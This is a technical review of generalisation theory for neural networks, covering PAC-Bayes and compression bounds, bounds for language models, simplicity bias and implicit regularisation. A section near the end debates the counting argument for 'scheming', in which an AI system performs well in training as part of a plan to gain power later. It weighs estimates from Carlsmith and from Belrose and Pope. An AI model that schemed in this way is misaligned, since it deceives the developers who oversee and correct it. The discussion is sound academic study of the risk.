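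Small changes to training can alter a measure such as the path norm far more than they alter test error. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained a 50-layer ResNet on pictures of clothing. With stochastic gradient descent, the path norm began near 100,000 on small training sets and fell steadily as the sets grew. With Adam, it was around 0.1 and rose and fell as the sets grew. Reducing Adam's step size tenfold brought it back to between 100,000 and a million on small training sets. The test error barely changed. One would expect this if each optimiser keeps a different norm small, since a bound that uses one fixed norm would then suit only some optimisers.

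### Limits on any estimate from the data and the learned function

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) studied methods that estimate test error from only the training set and the learned function, whether or not they use uniform convergence. They proved that if the function class has VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 training examples, no such method is accurate to better than about 1/8 for every learner and every distribution.

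The reason builds on the earlier proof that no algorithm learns well on every distribution. As there, coin flips label a set of inputs that the class shatters, here d of them. Compare two learners:

- One always outputs the same function, which happens to be the true one. Its test error is 0.
- The other picks at random among the functions that fit the training examples. As in that proof, its test error is at least about 1/4.

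In both cases, the estimator receives a random set of labelled examples and a function that fits them but assigns random labels everywhere else. Nothing in this input distinguishes the two cases, so the estimator must give the same estimate for both. Even the midpoint of the two true values, 1/8, is off by 1/8 in each case.

The theorem implies that a bound which holds for all learners and distributions must be loose for many of them. It does not show whether a particular bound is loose for gradient descent on photographs. Gastpar and colleagues think the theorem applies to bounds that use spectral norms, path norms or sharpness, but acknowledge that others may disagree. Testing a network on held-out examples avoids the limit because it uses extra data.

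### Why knowing the algorithm is not enough

An estimate of test error can be more accurate if it also takes the learning algorithm into account. For example, if the algorithm always outputs the same function, the training error is an accurate estimate of the test error. But Gastpar and colleagues proved that when a learner has too little data to do well on all tasks, the better it performs on the tasks it is suited to, the less accurately anyone can estimate its test error across all tasks.

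Suppose each input has three bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of bits in some unknown subset are 1. The learner chooses a subset that fits its training examples, leaving out the third bit when it can. Given 100 with label 1 and 010 with label 0, it chooses the rule that the label equals the first bit. If that is the true rule, its test error is 0. If the true subset is instead the first and third bits, the two examples have the same labels, but the learner is wrong on half of all inputs. Someone who knows the algorithm fully can therefore predict which rule it will choose from these examples, but cannot tell whether that rule is true.

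Gastpar and colleagues proved that, for learners with this kind of preference, no estimate is reliably within 0.25 of the test error. In a version with 11 possible labels, every estimator is off by about 0.45 at least 40% of the time, averaged over the possible rules. This is little better than tossing a coin to decide whether the learner succeeded. These tasks are artificial, but neural networks can represent such rules, and gradient descent can learn them in some specially designed networks.

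An assumption about the distribution avoids the trade-off by removing one of the possibilities. If we assume that the third bit never matters, the learner's rule must be the true one, and 0 is the correct estimate. The assumption supplies the missing fact that the learner's preference suits the task, and the learner and its training data can stay the same. Gastpar and colleagues therefore recommend stating which distributions a new bound is meant for, or else assuming that the algorithm cannot learn any collection of tasks that triggers the trade-off.

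*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) suggests using unlabelled examples to add information about the distribution, and describes a way to estimate test error from them that was very accurate in practice. Unlabelled examples would not help with the three-bit task, because the inputs are the same whichever rule is true. The method's success must therefore depend on some further relationship between real data and the functions that trained networks learn.

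## Bounds that give simple functions more weight

No bound computed only from the training data and the learned function can be tight for every learner and every distribution. But a bound can be tight for some functions and loose for others, and if networks tend to learn simple functions, it makes sense to make the bound tight for those. This takes a small change to the classical proof and does not shrink the hypothesis class.

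### Unequal shares of the failure probability

The proof for a finite class divided the allowed failure probability δ equally among the |H| functions in the class, so each got δ/|H|. Suppose instead that each function f gets a weight P(f), fixed before anyone sees the data, and that the weights add up to at most 1.

1. Allow f to fail with probability δ·P(f). By the union bound, the probability that any function fails is still at most δ.
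2. By the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, the test error of f exceeds its training error by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2mε²).
3. Setting this equal to δ·P(f) and solving for ε gives

ε(f) = √((ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every function's test error is at most its training error plus its own ε(f). The formula does not include the size of the class, so the class can be countably infinite. Researchers call P a prior, but it need not describe anyone's beliefs. The bound still holds if P is badly chosen, but it will be loose.

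Code lengths are a convenient source of weights. If each function has a binary codeword and no codeword is the beginning of another, the weights P(f) = 2^(−length) add up to at most 1. For a function with a 1,000-bit codeword, ln(1/P(f)) is about 693, so with 50,000 examples and 95% confidence the gap is at most about 0.08. This holds even if the class contains every network with a million 32-bit parameters, for which equal shares gave a bound of 15. The bound is still 15 for a network that needs all 32 million bits to describe.

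Unlike Rademacher complexity, this bound can differ between real and random labels. There are 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to give 50,000 images one of two labels, and functions with codes shorter than 49,990 bits can produce fewer than one in a thousand of them. A network that fits random labels therefore almost always needs a code at least that long. Its error bound is then at least 0.59, which is higher than the 0.5 error rate expected from guessing.

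### PAC-Bayes bounds

When weights are continuous, any single setting usually has prior probability zero, which makes ln(1/P(f)) infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by covering a randomised network, which draws its weights from a distribution Q for each prediction. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, give the version due to David McAllester. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

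average test error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ) + 2) / (2m − 1)),

where both averages are over weights drawn from Q. The prior P must be fixed in advance, but Q can depend on the data. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) over weights w drawn from Q. If Q is the prior restricted to a region that holds a share p of it, the divergence is ln(1/p).

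Suppose a single weight has a uniform prior between −1 and 1. If the network works only when the weight is within 0.01 of some value, that region holds 1% of the prior, and the complexity term in the PAC-Bayes bound is ln 100, or about 4.6. If the weight only has to be within 0.1, the term falls to about 2.3. Flat minima can lead to smaller PAC-Bayes bounds because their weights need less precision.

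### The first useful bounds for trained networks

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, applied this to fully connected networks that separated the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. After ordinary training on 55,000 images, they placed a Gaussian distribution around the learned weights. They then used gradient descent to adjust its centre and its width in each direction to minimise the bound. They centred the prior on the random starting weights, so the penalty in the bound depended on how far training had moved the weights rather than on their size.

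For a network with 471,000 weights, the divergence was 5,144 and a slightly tighter version of the theorem limited the test error to 16.1%. A network of the same design trained on random labels had a divergence of 201,131 and a vacuous bound. Across six networks trained on the true labels, the bounds ranged from 16% to 22%, although the randomised networks' measured error was about 3%. A network with five times as many weights had a bound only six percentage points higher.

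Compression bounds use code lengths instead, so they can cover a single network with fixed weights. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) compressed trained networks with standard engineering methods and obtained an upper bound of 96.5% on the error rate on ImageNet, where guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time. The paper describes its bounds as "far from tight".

Lotfi and colleagues got shorter codes by training networks to be compressible from the start. They computed the weights as θ₀ + Aw, where θ₀ is a random starting point and A is a fixed random matrix, and trained only the short vector w. A random seed reproduces θ₀ and A, so the code has to contain little more than w, rounded to a few levels. A longer w fits the data better but lengthens the code, and they chose the length that gave the best bound. For MNIST, the whole code took 0.38 kilobytes. These are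 the upper limits on test error, in per cent:

| Dataset | Guessing | Prior fixed before training | Prior learned from part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 58.2 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 94.6 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 99.9 | 93.5 | 40.9 |

The bounds in the last column look far better but explain much less. To get them, the researchers trained a network on part of the data, centred the prior on that network and computed the bound from the remaining examples. The divergence was almost zero because nearly all the learning had happened in setting the prior, so the bound does little more than check a finished network on held-out data.

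When the prior was fixed before training, the bounds depended on structure in the data. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network was more compressible than an MLP with the same number of weights (500,000), and had a better bound. Shuffling the pixels reversed this, and shuffling the labels raised every bound to 100%. Replacing stochastic gradient descent with full-batch training changed the bound for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 only from 74.7% to 75.3%. One failure was that the method gave better bounds to smaller networks, although larger ones usually predict better.

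### From documents to tokens

Language models are usually judged by their loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct next token. This loss has no upper limit, so the proof doesn't apply directly. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) solves this by mixing the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing, which caps the loss.

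"Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models" treats each document as one example, because tokens within a document are not independent. That left so few examples that the model had to be compressed severely. For a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the bound was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. The compressed model had a measured loss of 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for an uncompressed one, and its text was often ungrammatical.

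Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead. They replaced Hoeffding's inequality with a version for dependent sequences, which compares each token's loss with its expected value given the preceding text. With 1.2 trillion tokens, they could afford much longer codes. Storing the LLaMA2 models at about 2 bits per weight was enough, with no special training:

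| Model | Bound, bits per token |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion parameters | 4.28 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion parameters | 4.51 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion parameters | 6.39 |
| Guessing | 14.97 |

The bound gets worse as the models grow, because the code length grows with the number of weights.

### One parameter per 20 tokens

Developers tend to enlarge the model and the dataset together. Using about 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation.

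Language models trained at this ratio have fewer parameters than examples if each token counts as an example, so by that count they are not overparameterised. They also cannot fit their text exactly, because 20 tokens contain far more unpredictable information than one parameter can store. If each document counts as an example, however, they have hundreds of times more parameters than examples.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, derived a tighter bound for models trained at this ratio. Leaving out a negligible term, the gap in nats (units of about 1.44 bits) is at most

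C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + the loss added by rounding the weights,

where C = (N/D) · b · ln 2. Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, b the number of bits stored per parameter and V the size of the vocabulary. Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The main term contains C where the earlier bound had √C, which is an improvement because C is well below 1.

For an illustration, they take V = 50,000, b = 3 and N/D = 1/20, and round C up to 1/9:

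| Source of the gap | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| Complexity of the model, C ln V | 1.22 |
| Variation in the loss, Σ√C | 0.03 |
| Mixing in uniform guesses, √(2C) | 0.47 |
| Rounding the weights | 0.10 |
| Total | about 1.8 |

Adding this to a typical training loss of 2 nats gives a limit of 3.8, compared with about 11 for guessing. The model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 7 on its training text, and the bound guarantees about 1 in 45, while guessing gives 1 in 50,000.

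The guarantee limits the average loss if each token in the training text were drawn again, with everything before it unchanged. It therefore covers new next tokens only in contexts from the training data, not in new documents. Memorising the text would still not be enough to do well, because many contexts have several plausible continuations. Lotfi and colleagues estimated this loss for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with the models' accuracy on other tasks. The correlation is encouraging, but it comes from a few related models and does not extend the guarantee to new documents.

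### Requential coding

A code made from rounded weights grows with the number of weights even if the model has learned very little. One can instead encode the training process that produced the model. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, do this with two models, a student and a teacher. The aim is to describe the student in as few bits as possible:

1. The sender and the receiver start with identical copies of the student and the same random seed.
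2. The student generates a numbered list of possible training batches. The shared seed lets both sides produce the same list.
3. The sender also has the teacher, which has usually trained on real data. The sender selects a batch from the list so that the selected batches follow the teacher's distribution.
4. The sender records only the batch's number. Both copies of the student train on that batch, and the process repeats.

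The recorded numbers are enough to rebuild the trained student without the teacher or the real data. The number of bits needed to record each selection is roughly the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's distributions. If the student gives two words equal probability and the teacher gives the first word a probability of one, recording the selection takes about one bit. If the two distributions match, it takes almost none. An older method, prequential coding, records the actual training text, including the parts nobody could have predicted.

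For language models trained at 20 tokens per parameter, the code takes close to one bit per parameter. If we put one bit into the formula above, assume no loss from rounding and leave the other values unchanged, the gap would fall from 1.8 to about 0.7 nats. In experiments, Qiu and colleagues got tighter bounds than a 4-bit code would give even if rounding to 4 bits did not make the model worse.

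Their bound improves as models grow, whether the amount of data stays fixed or grows with them. At 20 tokens per parameter, the bits per parameter fall as a power of model size. If this trend continued indefinitely, the bound on the generalisation gap would shrink to zero. Larger models also needed fewer total bits to reach a given loss, so the code favours large models, reversing the earlier preference for small ones.

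Repeating data, by contrast, worsened the bound after about one pass. As a model made repeated passes over the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling, but the complexity term rose faster. A code based only on the number of weights would not have captured this rise in complexity, because that number stays fixed during training.

Fine-tuning is an easier case because the pretrained model is fixed in advance, so only the change to it has to be encoded. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied models with billions of parameters trained by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, such as mathematics and programming. They also distilled a teacher model into a student model whose changes from the pretrained model they could describe with very few numbers. The guaranteed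 accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy, and the students kept 84–97% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning.

### Wilson's case that no new theory is needed

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues from these results that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization". Wilson co-authored all the language-model pretraining bounds above. PAC-Bayes and weighted bounds are decades old, as Wilson points out, and the weighted bound appears in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook.

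Wilson's main idea is a soft inductive bias, which allows every function but favours some over others. One example is a polynomial of high degree, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, trained with the penalty Σ γʲwⱼ², where γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty if it is on x, but 1,024 if it is on x¹⁰. If the data lie on a straight line, training finds a fit close to that line. If the data are noise, training can still fit them by using the heavily penalised high powers. In Wilson's tests on three problems, a penalised polynomial of degree 15 predicted as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15, whatever the amount of data.

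This shows that a model able to fit noise need not do badly on structured data. Wilson is right that suitable theorems already existed, if classical theory is understood broadly. But the polynomial's preference for simple functions comes from a hand-written penalty, whereas a network's has to come from its architecture, starting weights and optimiser. Wilson acknowledges the difference and describes the stronger compression bias of larger models as "a fascinating open question".

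Two of Wilson's supporting points are weaker than they appear. Wilson cites a 16.6% bound for CIFAR-10 as evidence that the bounds can be tight, but that result depends on a prior learned from part of the data. Without such a prior, the bound is 58.2%. Wilson also cites Chiang and colleagues' guess-and-check experiments to argue that the optimiser's bias is unnecessary, but Peleg and Hein later found that gradient descent removed most of the errors that random networks made.

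### What the bounds measure

A compression bound applies to a network that is already trained and compressed. If the network's code is short and its training error is low, the bound guarantees that it will predict well, but not that training will produce such a network. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not explain why the complexity is low. Lotfi and colleagues write that the mechanism by which larger models become more compressible "is not clear".

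One reply is that the theorem connects short codes to good predictions, and other work can explain why the networks have short codes, for example by showing that simple functions fill more of the weight space. The experiments with shuffled pixels and labels support this division, since damaging the structure of the data made the networks both less compressible and worse at predicting. But the explanation of why the codes are short, which is the part that concerns implicit bias, is still incomplete.

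Another objection is that many of the bounds cover a modified network rather than the one people wanted to understand. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, note that nothing generally controls the difference between the two networks. Zhang and Louis add that a bound that allows a high training error in return for a short code may reflect how good the compression method is more than how the original network generalises. In one of their tests, the KL term hardly changed as the training set grew, which suggests that it did not reflect how training changed with more data. A stable KL term is not a fault in itself, since a fixed rule does not need a longer description when more examples confirm it.

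The objection is strong for the compressed GPT-2, which predicted far worse than the original. It is weaker for the LLaMA2 models, because people do use language models with rounded weights, and the rounding adds little loss. Requential coding falls in between. Its guarantee covers the student and not the teacher, but if developers had trained the model by distillation, the student would be the model they wanted to understand.

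Than and Phan propose a bound for unmodified networks, but their theorem cannot be correct as stated, because it has no penalty for how much the network depends on its training data. Suppose a rule memorises 100 million coin-flip labels and always gives the same answer on new inputs. With the inputs divided into 10,000 equally likely regions, the theorem implies that the rule's test error is at most about 6%, but its true test error is 50%.

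Held-out data is enough to bound a network's test error. Dziugaite and Roy obtained an upper bound of about 3% this way, compared with 16% or more from their PAC-Bayes bounds. The value of compression bounds therefore depends on how well they explain why networks generalise.

### Algorithmic stability

Stability bounds use an algorithm's sensitivity to individual training examples, and require neither a short code nor a prior. An algorithm is uniformly stable with constant β if replacing one training example changes the expected loss on any input by at most β. The expected generalisation gap is then at most β, because a training example differs from a new one only in that the algorithm trained on it.

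Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, proved that stochastic gradient descent is stable if it takes few steps. For convex losses, whose curvature is never negative, *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) gives their bound as

β ≤ (2M²/N) · Σ αₜ,

where N is the number of examples, αₜ is the size of step t and M is the steepest slope of the loss as the weights change. One can derive it by comparing two runs that make the same random choices on datasets differing in one example:

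1. Most steps use an example that both datasets share. With a convex loss and small enough steps, these never move the two sets of weights further apart.
2. With probability 1/N, a step uses the example that differs. Each run then moves by at most αₜM, so the distance between them grows by at most 2αₜM.
3. Adding up the steps gives an average distance of at most (2M/N) · Σ αₜ. Multiplying by M gives the largest possible difference in loss.

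With M = 1, a constant step size of 0.1 and 50,000 examples, the bound is 0.2 after one pass through the data and 1 after five. Training for less time or with smaller steps gives a better guarantee.

The first part of this argument fails for neural networks because their losses are nonconvex. Where the loss curves downwards, a step on the same example can push the two runs apart, and later steps can push them further. If each step increased the distance between them by 0.1%, the distance would be 148 times as large after 5,000 steps and about 5 × 10²¹ times as large after 50,000. Hardt and colleagues also proved worst-case bounds for nonconvex losses, but these are useful only if training is short or the steps shrink quickly.

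Training time also explains little of the difference between real and random labels, since Zhang and colleagues' networks took only a small constant factor longer to fit the random ones.

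## Where the bias misleads and what it fails to explain

To explain why networks generalise, we need a claim about real data as well as about networks, because a preference for simple functions helps only when the true rule is simple too.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 makes this dependence exact. If every possible labelling of the inputs is equally likely, every learner gets half of the unseen yes-or-no labels right on average, so a network that beats chance on some labellings must do worse than chance on others. Suppose there are eight possible inputs and the learner has seen the labels of six. The other two have four possible labellings. Whatever the learner predicts, both predictions are right for one labelling, only one is right for two labellings, and neither is right for the last, which averages to one correct prediction out of two.

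Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that the theorem averages over the wrong problems. Almost all possible labellings are incompressible. Fewer than one string of bits in a million has a description at least 21 bits shorter than itself. Real labels, however, can be compressed using a trained network. If sender and receiver both have the images, the sender can transmit a compact network and then only the information needed to correct its predictions. A label to which the network gives probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits to send.

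Listing the labels of 50,000 images in ten classes directly takes about 166,000 bits. If describing a network takes 50,000 bits and correcting its predictions takes an average of one bit per image, the total is 100,000 bits. The probability of saving that many bits on random labels is below 2⁻⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰. Goldblum and colleagues achieved large savings on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of the tabular datasets they tried.

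Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks are biased towards low complexity even outside the domains they were designed for. They arranged the columns of tables, such as airline delay records, as pixels and trained convolutional networks on them. These tables have no spatial structure, yet compression bounds accounted for most of the networks' accuracy. The researchers also report that the 2020 language model GPT-3 assigns higher probability to number sequences that short formulas generate, and that language models with random weights have a similar bias.

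### Whether "simple" has a fixed meaning

The length of the shortest program for a dataset depends on the programming language. Adding a one-symbol command that prints a particular dataset makes that dataset as simple as possible. The standard reply is that changing languages adds at most a constant to this length, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) doubts that one can always ignore this constant.

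The choice of description language matters more for some claims than for others. Even if a translator between two languages took several thousand bits, most of a 66,000-bit saving would remain, so the evidence that real labels are far from random is strong. Implicit bias, however, concerns the choice between functions that all fit the training data, and their shortest descriptions may differ by only a few hundred bits. Two reasonable languages could then rank those functions in opposite orders. Goldblum and colleagues' results show that the implicit bias of networks overlaps with the regularities of real data, but not that both follow the same measure of simplicity.

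### Networks that rely on the simplest feature

A better rule may exist even when a simple one fits most of the data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which they knew the complexity of every useful feature. Each input had 50 coordinates. In the simplest kind of coordinate, a single threshold at zero separated positive from negative examples. In the others, the two classes alternated in five or seven bands, so separating them took four or six thresholds.

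Replacing a coordinate's values with values from randomly chosen examples removes any connection with the label, which makes it possible to test whether a trained network used that coordinate. A similar test used pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a vehicle, with 0 always above a car and 1 always above a truck.

| Features in the training data | Accuracy possible from the simplest | Accuracy possible from the others | What the networks used |
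|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold; 49 with five bands | 100% | 100% | Only the threshold |
| Digit; vehicle | 100% | At least 95.4% | Only the digit |
| One noisy threshold; 49 with seven bands | 95% | 100% | Only the noisy threshold |

In the last row, the bias harmed prediction on ordinary test data. Six fully connected networks reached 94.0% to 94.9% test accuracy, even after a search over step size, batch size, momentum and weight decay. When Shah and colleagues removed the noisy feature, the same kinds of network reached 100%. With the noisy feature, training accuracy was at least 98.4%, above the 95% achievable with that feature alone. The networks must therefore have fitted many of the ambiguous examples in ways that did not generalise, although 49 perfect features were available.

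Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer. In their simplified dataset, a classifier with a large margin would use both a one-threshold feature and a three-band feature, but after a few steps of gradient descent the network relied almost entirely on the first. This is consistent with the margin theorems, which describe the limit of very long training with a different loss, but it shows that a trained network can predict well while its margin is much smaller than the data allow.

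It is harder to establish how often this happens with natural data, because nobody has a general definition of a feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that the earlier demonstrations used partly artificial images for this reason. They give a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can also reduce accuracy for some groups in a balanced dataset with no obvious misleading feature, because one group's examples are more complex for the network.

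### Tasks that need more complex functions

If the bias towards simplicity is sometimes too strong, weakening it should improve accuracy on some tasks. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by learning the activation function from data. They represented it as about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the current activation function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve accuracy on held-out data. Each round started from new random weights, so the function had to work for more than one network.

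They measured complexity by how much a network's output moves up and down along straight lines between training inputs. The results varied by task:

- **Image classification:** The learned functions brought little benefit. When the search started from a ReLU, it ended at a smooth variant that closely resembles one already in common use.
- **Predicting a digit's value as a number:** The images were the same, but learned functions clearly improved accuracy, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.
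- **Tables of data:** Across 16 datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees. Learned functions closed the gap, although on some datasets a low complexity was still best.
- **Arithmetic on a fixed range of numbers:** On modular addition, networks with learned functions reached good test accuracy about ten times faster. The long delay between fitting the training data and predicting well, known as grokking, largely disappeared.

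These gains are consistent with the finding that convolutional networks predict well on tables. Labels in a table can be much simpler than random ones and still change more abruptly than a ReLU network's typical function. For example, sales may differ sharply between Sunday and Monday. Complexity also doesn't fully explain accuracy, since two kinds of network with the same measured complexity had different accuracy on one image dataset. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) argues for distinguishing between kinds of image task too, rather than assuming the bias always helps.

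Teney and colleagues also used pictures that combined digits with objects from CIFAR-10. A ReLU network learned only from the digits and did no better than chance when the digits became uninformative. This is shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a feature that works in training but may fail elsewhere. With different activation functions, networks relied more on one part of the picture or the other, but with enough training they again relied mainly on the simpler part.

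### Parity functions and vanishing gradients

Some rules have short descriptions and fit in small networks, but gradient descent has almost no chance of finding them. In one example, each input has 100 yes-or-no values, and the label depends on whether an unknown set of 50 of them contains an odd or even number of "yes" values. A network with one hidden layer can compute this parity function with 50 ReLUs and about 5,100 weights. Each unit adds up the relevant inputs, and the output layer combines the units into a zigzag that alternates between the two labels as the number of "yes" values rises.

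Training fails because the gradient contains almost no information about which inputs matter. Let χ be the true label, written as +1 or −1, let f be the network's output, and let g be the derivative of f with respect to one weight. For half the squared error, the gradient for that weight is the average over all inputs of

(f − χ)·g = f·g − χ·g.

Only the average of χ·g depends on the unknown rule χ. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible parity rules, one for each subset of the inputs, and no two are correlated, so the squares of these averages, summed over all the rules, cannot exceed the average of g². For a typical rule, the square is at most about 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the average of g², so the informative part of the gradient is at most about 10⁻¹⁵ times the typical size of g. The random error in a gradient estimated from B examples shrinks like 1/√B, so detecting the signal would take about 10³⁰ examples.

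Training fails even though the examples contain enough information to identify the rule and the capacity of the class is not too large. Each example gives one linear equation modulo 2 in 100 unknowns, one for whether each input matters. With 110 random examples, Gaussian elimination finds the rule about 99.9% of the time. The rule can be encoded in 100 bits, so with 50,000 examples a compression bound would limit its generalisation gap to under 3 percentage points, but this doesn't help a training method that never finds the rule.

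The calculation assumes that gradients are averaged over many new examples. Some specially designed networks can avoid the problem, and it is much less severe when only a few inputs matter or when the target contains easier terms that reveal the relevant inputs one at a time. Still, parity shows that gradient descent does not simply favour the function with the shortest program. Shah and colleagues' banded features are a mild case of the same difficulty. Networks quickly learn five or seven bands, but gradient methods can fail on periodic functions with many bands.

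### Beyond the training distribution

All the guarantees for test error concern new examples from the training distribution. In the pictures of digits and vehicles, a function that uses only the digit and one that uses only the vehicle can both have zero test error. But the two functions disagree on every picture that pairs the digit 0 with a truck.

The two functions agree on the training distribution, so the learner's bias determines which one it learns. Neither tighter bounds nor a perfect measurement of test error can remove this ambiguity. Knowing the bias therefore matters even more for predicting behaviour under new conditions than for predicting ordinary test error. Experiments show which function to expect in this case, but for most trained systems nobody can list the alternatives.

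### The counting argument about scheming

The same ambiguity underlies a dispute about advanced AI. Carlsmith uses "scheming" for an AI system that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. One argument for expecting it compares the number of possible goals:

1. A system that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as the one its developers reward.
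2. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because performing well in training could serve them all.
3. More of the systems that earn high reward are therefore schemers.
4. Other things equal, training should be expected to produce one.

Carlsmith does not fully accept the last step, because training may favour one kind of system over another. If schemers' goals outnumbered the rest by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, a hundred training steps that each halved the possibilities could cancel the advantage. Carlsmith relies on a looser version of the argument, that the many ways to become a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously. Carlsmith estimates a chance of about 25% that goal-directed systems that understand their situation, trained with methods like those of 2023, would be schemers, and describes this number as a gut judgement.

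Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same counting argument would predict that networks never generalise. Their example is a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers is wrong nearly everywhere else, yet trained networks do generalise. They trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

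In a comment on the essay, Carlsmith defended the looser argument with an analogy. Suppose Bob ate out in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who doesn't know Bob's tastes should take seriously the possibility that he ate at a Chinese restaurant. Learning that Bob once chose golf over the cinema, even though there were far more cinemas than golf courses, changes little. Carlsmith agreed that direct evidence about what training favours would outweigh any such count.

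Other critics objected that Belrose and Pope had counted functions when they should have counted programs or weight settings. The guess-and-check experiments support this distinction, since random weight settings that fit a few images usually predict much better than chance. The addition example therefore refutes only a count over functions. But nobody has counted schemers among weight settings, so the objection does not restore the original argument.

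*counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether one randomly picks the chord's endpoints, a point along a radius or the chord's midpoint. A commenter replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any natural way of counting. The author answered that this is itself a count over ways of counting, and that what matters is how training selects.

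Evidence that networks generalise also bears less directly on scheming than Belrose and Pope suggest. A successful schemer would behave well on new examples from the training distribution, so low test error cannot rule it out. Less dramatic differences in goals raise the same problem. If the only round gold objects in training are coins, a system that seeks coins and one that seeks round gold objects earn the same reward.

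Belrose and Pope's other evidence is more relevant because it concerns what training favours. They argue that networks tend to learn functions that change slowly with their inputs, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly when it noticed a subtle sign that it could escape. This tendency makes abrupt functions harder to learn, but not impossible. Carlsmith also doubts that simplicity strongly favours schemers. His reason is that a capable model already has to represent concepts such as honesty, so using one as a goal should add little complexity. No theorem about implicit bias yet describes goals in systems of this kind, and neither the 25% nor the 0.1% estimate follows from the theory.

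### Measuring implicit regularisation

Experiments might measure the bias of a realistic network if theory cannot derive it. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for an explicit penalty that would have the same effect as a feature of training. Their method assumes that the final weights minimise the training loss plus an unknown penalty, so the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel at those weights.

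Suppose the loss is ½(w − 3)² and training stops early, at w = 2, where the loss gradient is −1. A penalty of ½λw² has gradient 2λ there, so the two gradients cancel if λ = 0.5, and minimising the loss with this penalty gives w = 2. With many weights, the same λ has to satisfy one equation per weight. The more of the loss gradient a single λ can cancel, the better the penalty describes the effect of stopping early.

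The method recovered penalties that Rudoler and colleagues had added to deep ReLU networks, provided the penalties were neither very weak nor very strong. It also confirmed two theoretical predictions. Stopping early in linear regression with ten weights acted like a penalty on the squares of the weights that fades as training continues, and finite steps of size η acted like a penalty of η/4 times the squared length of the loss gradient.

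Theory explained dropout less well. For linear models, it describes dropout as a penalty on squared weights whose strength adapts to the data. Rudoler and colleagues fitted a single penalty strength to MNIST classifiers of several widths and depths, but the fitted penalty explained only a small part of the loss gradient. Retraining with that penalty instead of dropout did not reproduce the original networks' test performance. The linear result therefore does not extend to these networks in its simplest form, though a penalty that adapts to the data might do better.

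The method also cannot detect a preference among exact fits from the final weights alone. With squared loss, the gradient at an exact fit is zero, so the estimated penalty is zero. This is true even for overparameterised linear regression, where gradient descent from zero provably selects the fit of smallest norm. Examining individual steps can help detect the effects of minibatch noise and step size, but full-batch gradient descent with tiny steps follows the loss gradient almost exactly, leaving almost no deviation to measure. A penalty may also be the wrong way to describe the bias, since gradient descent on matrix factorisations can drive every norm to infinity.
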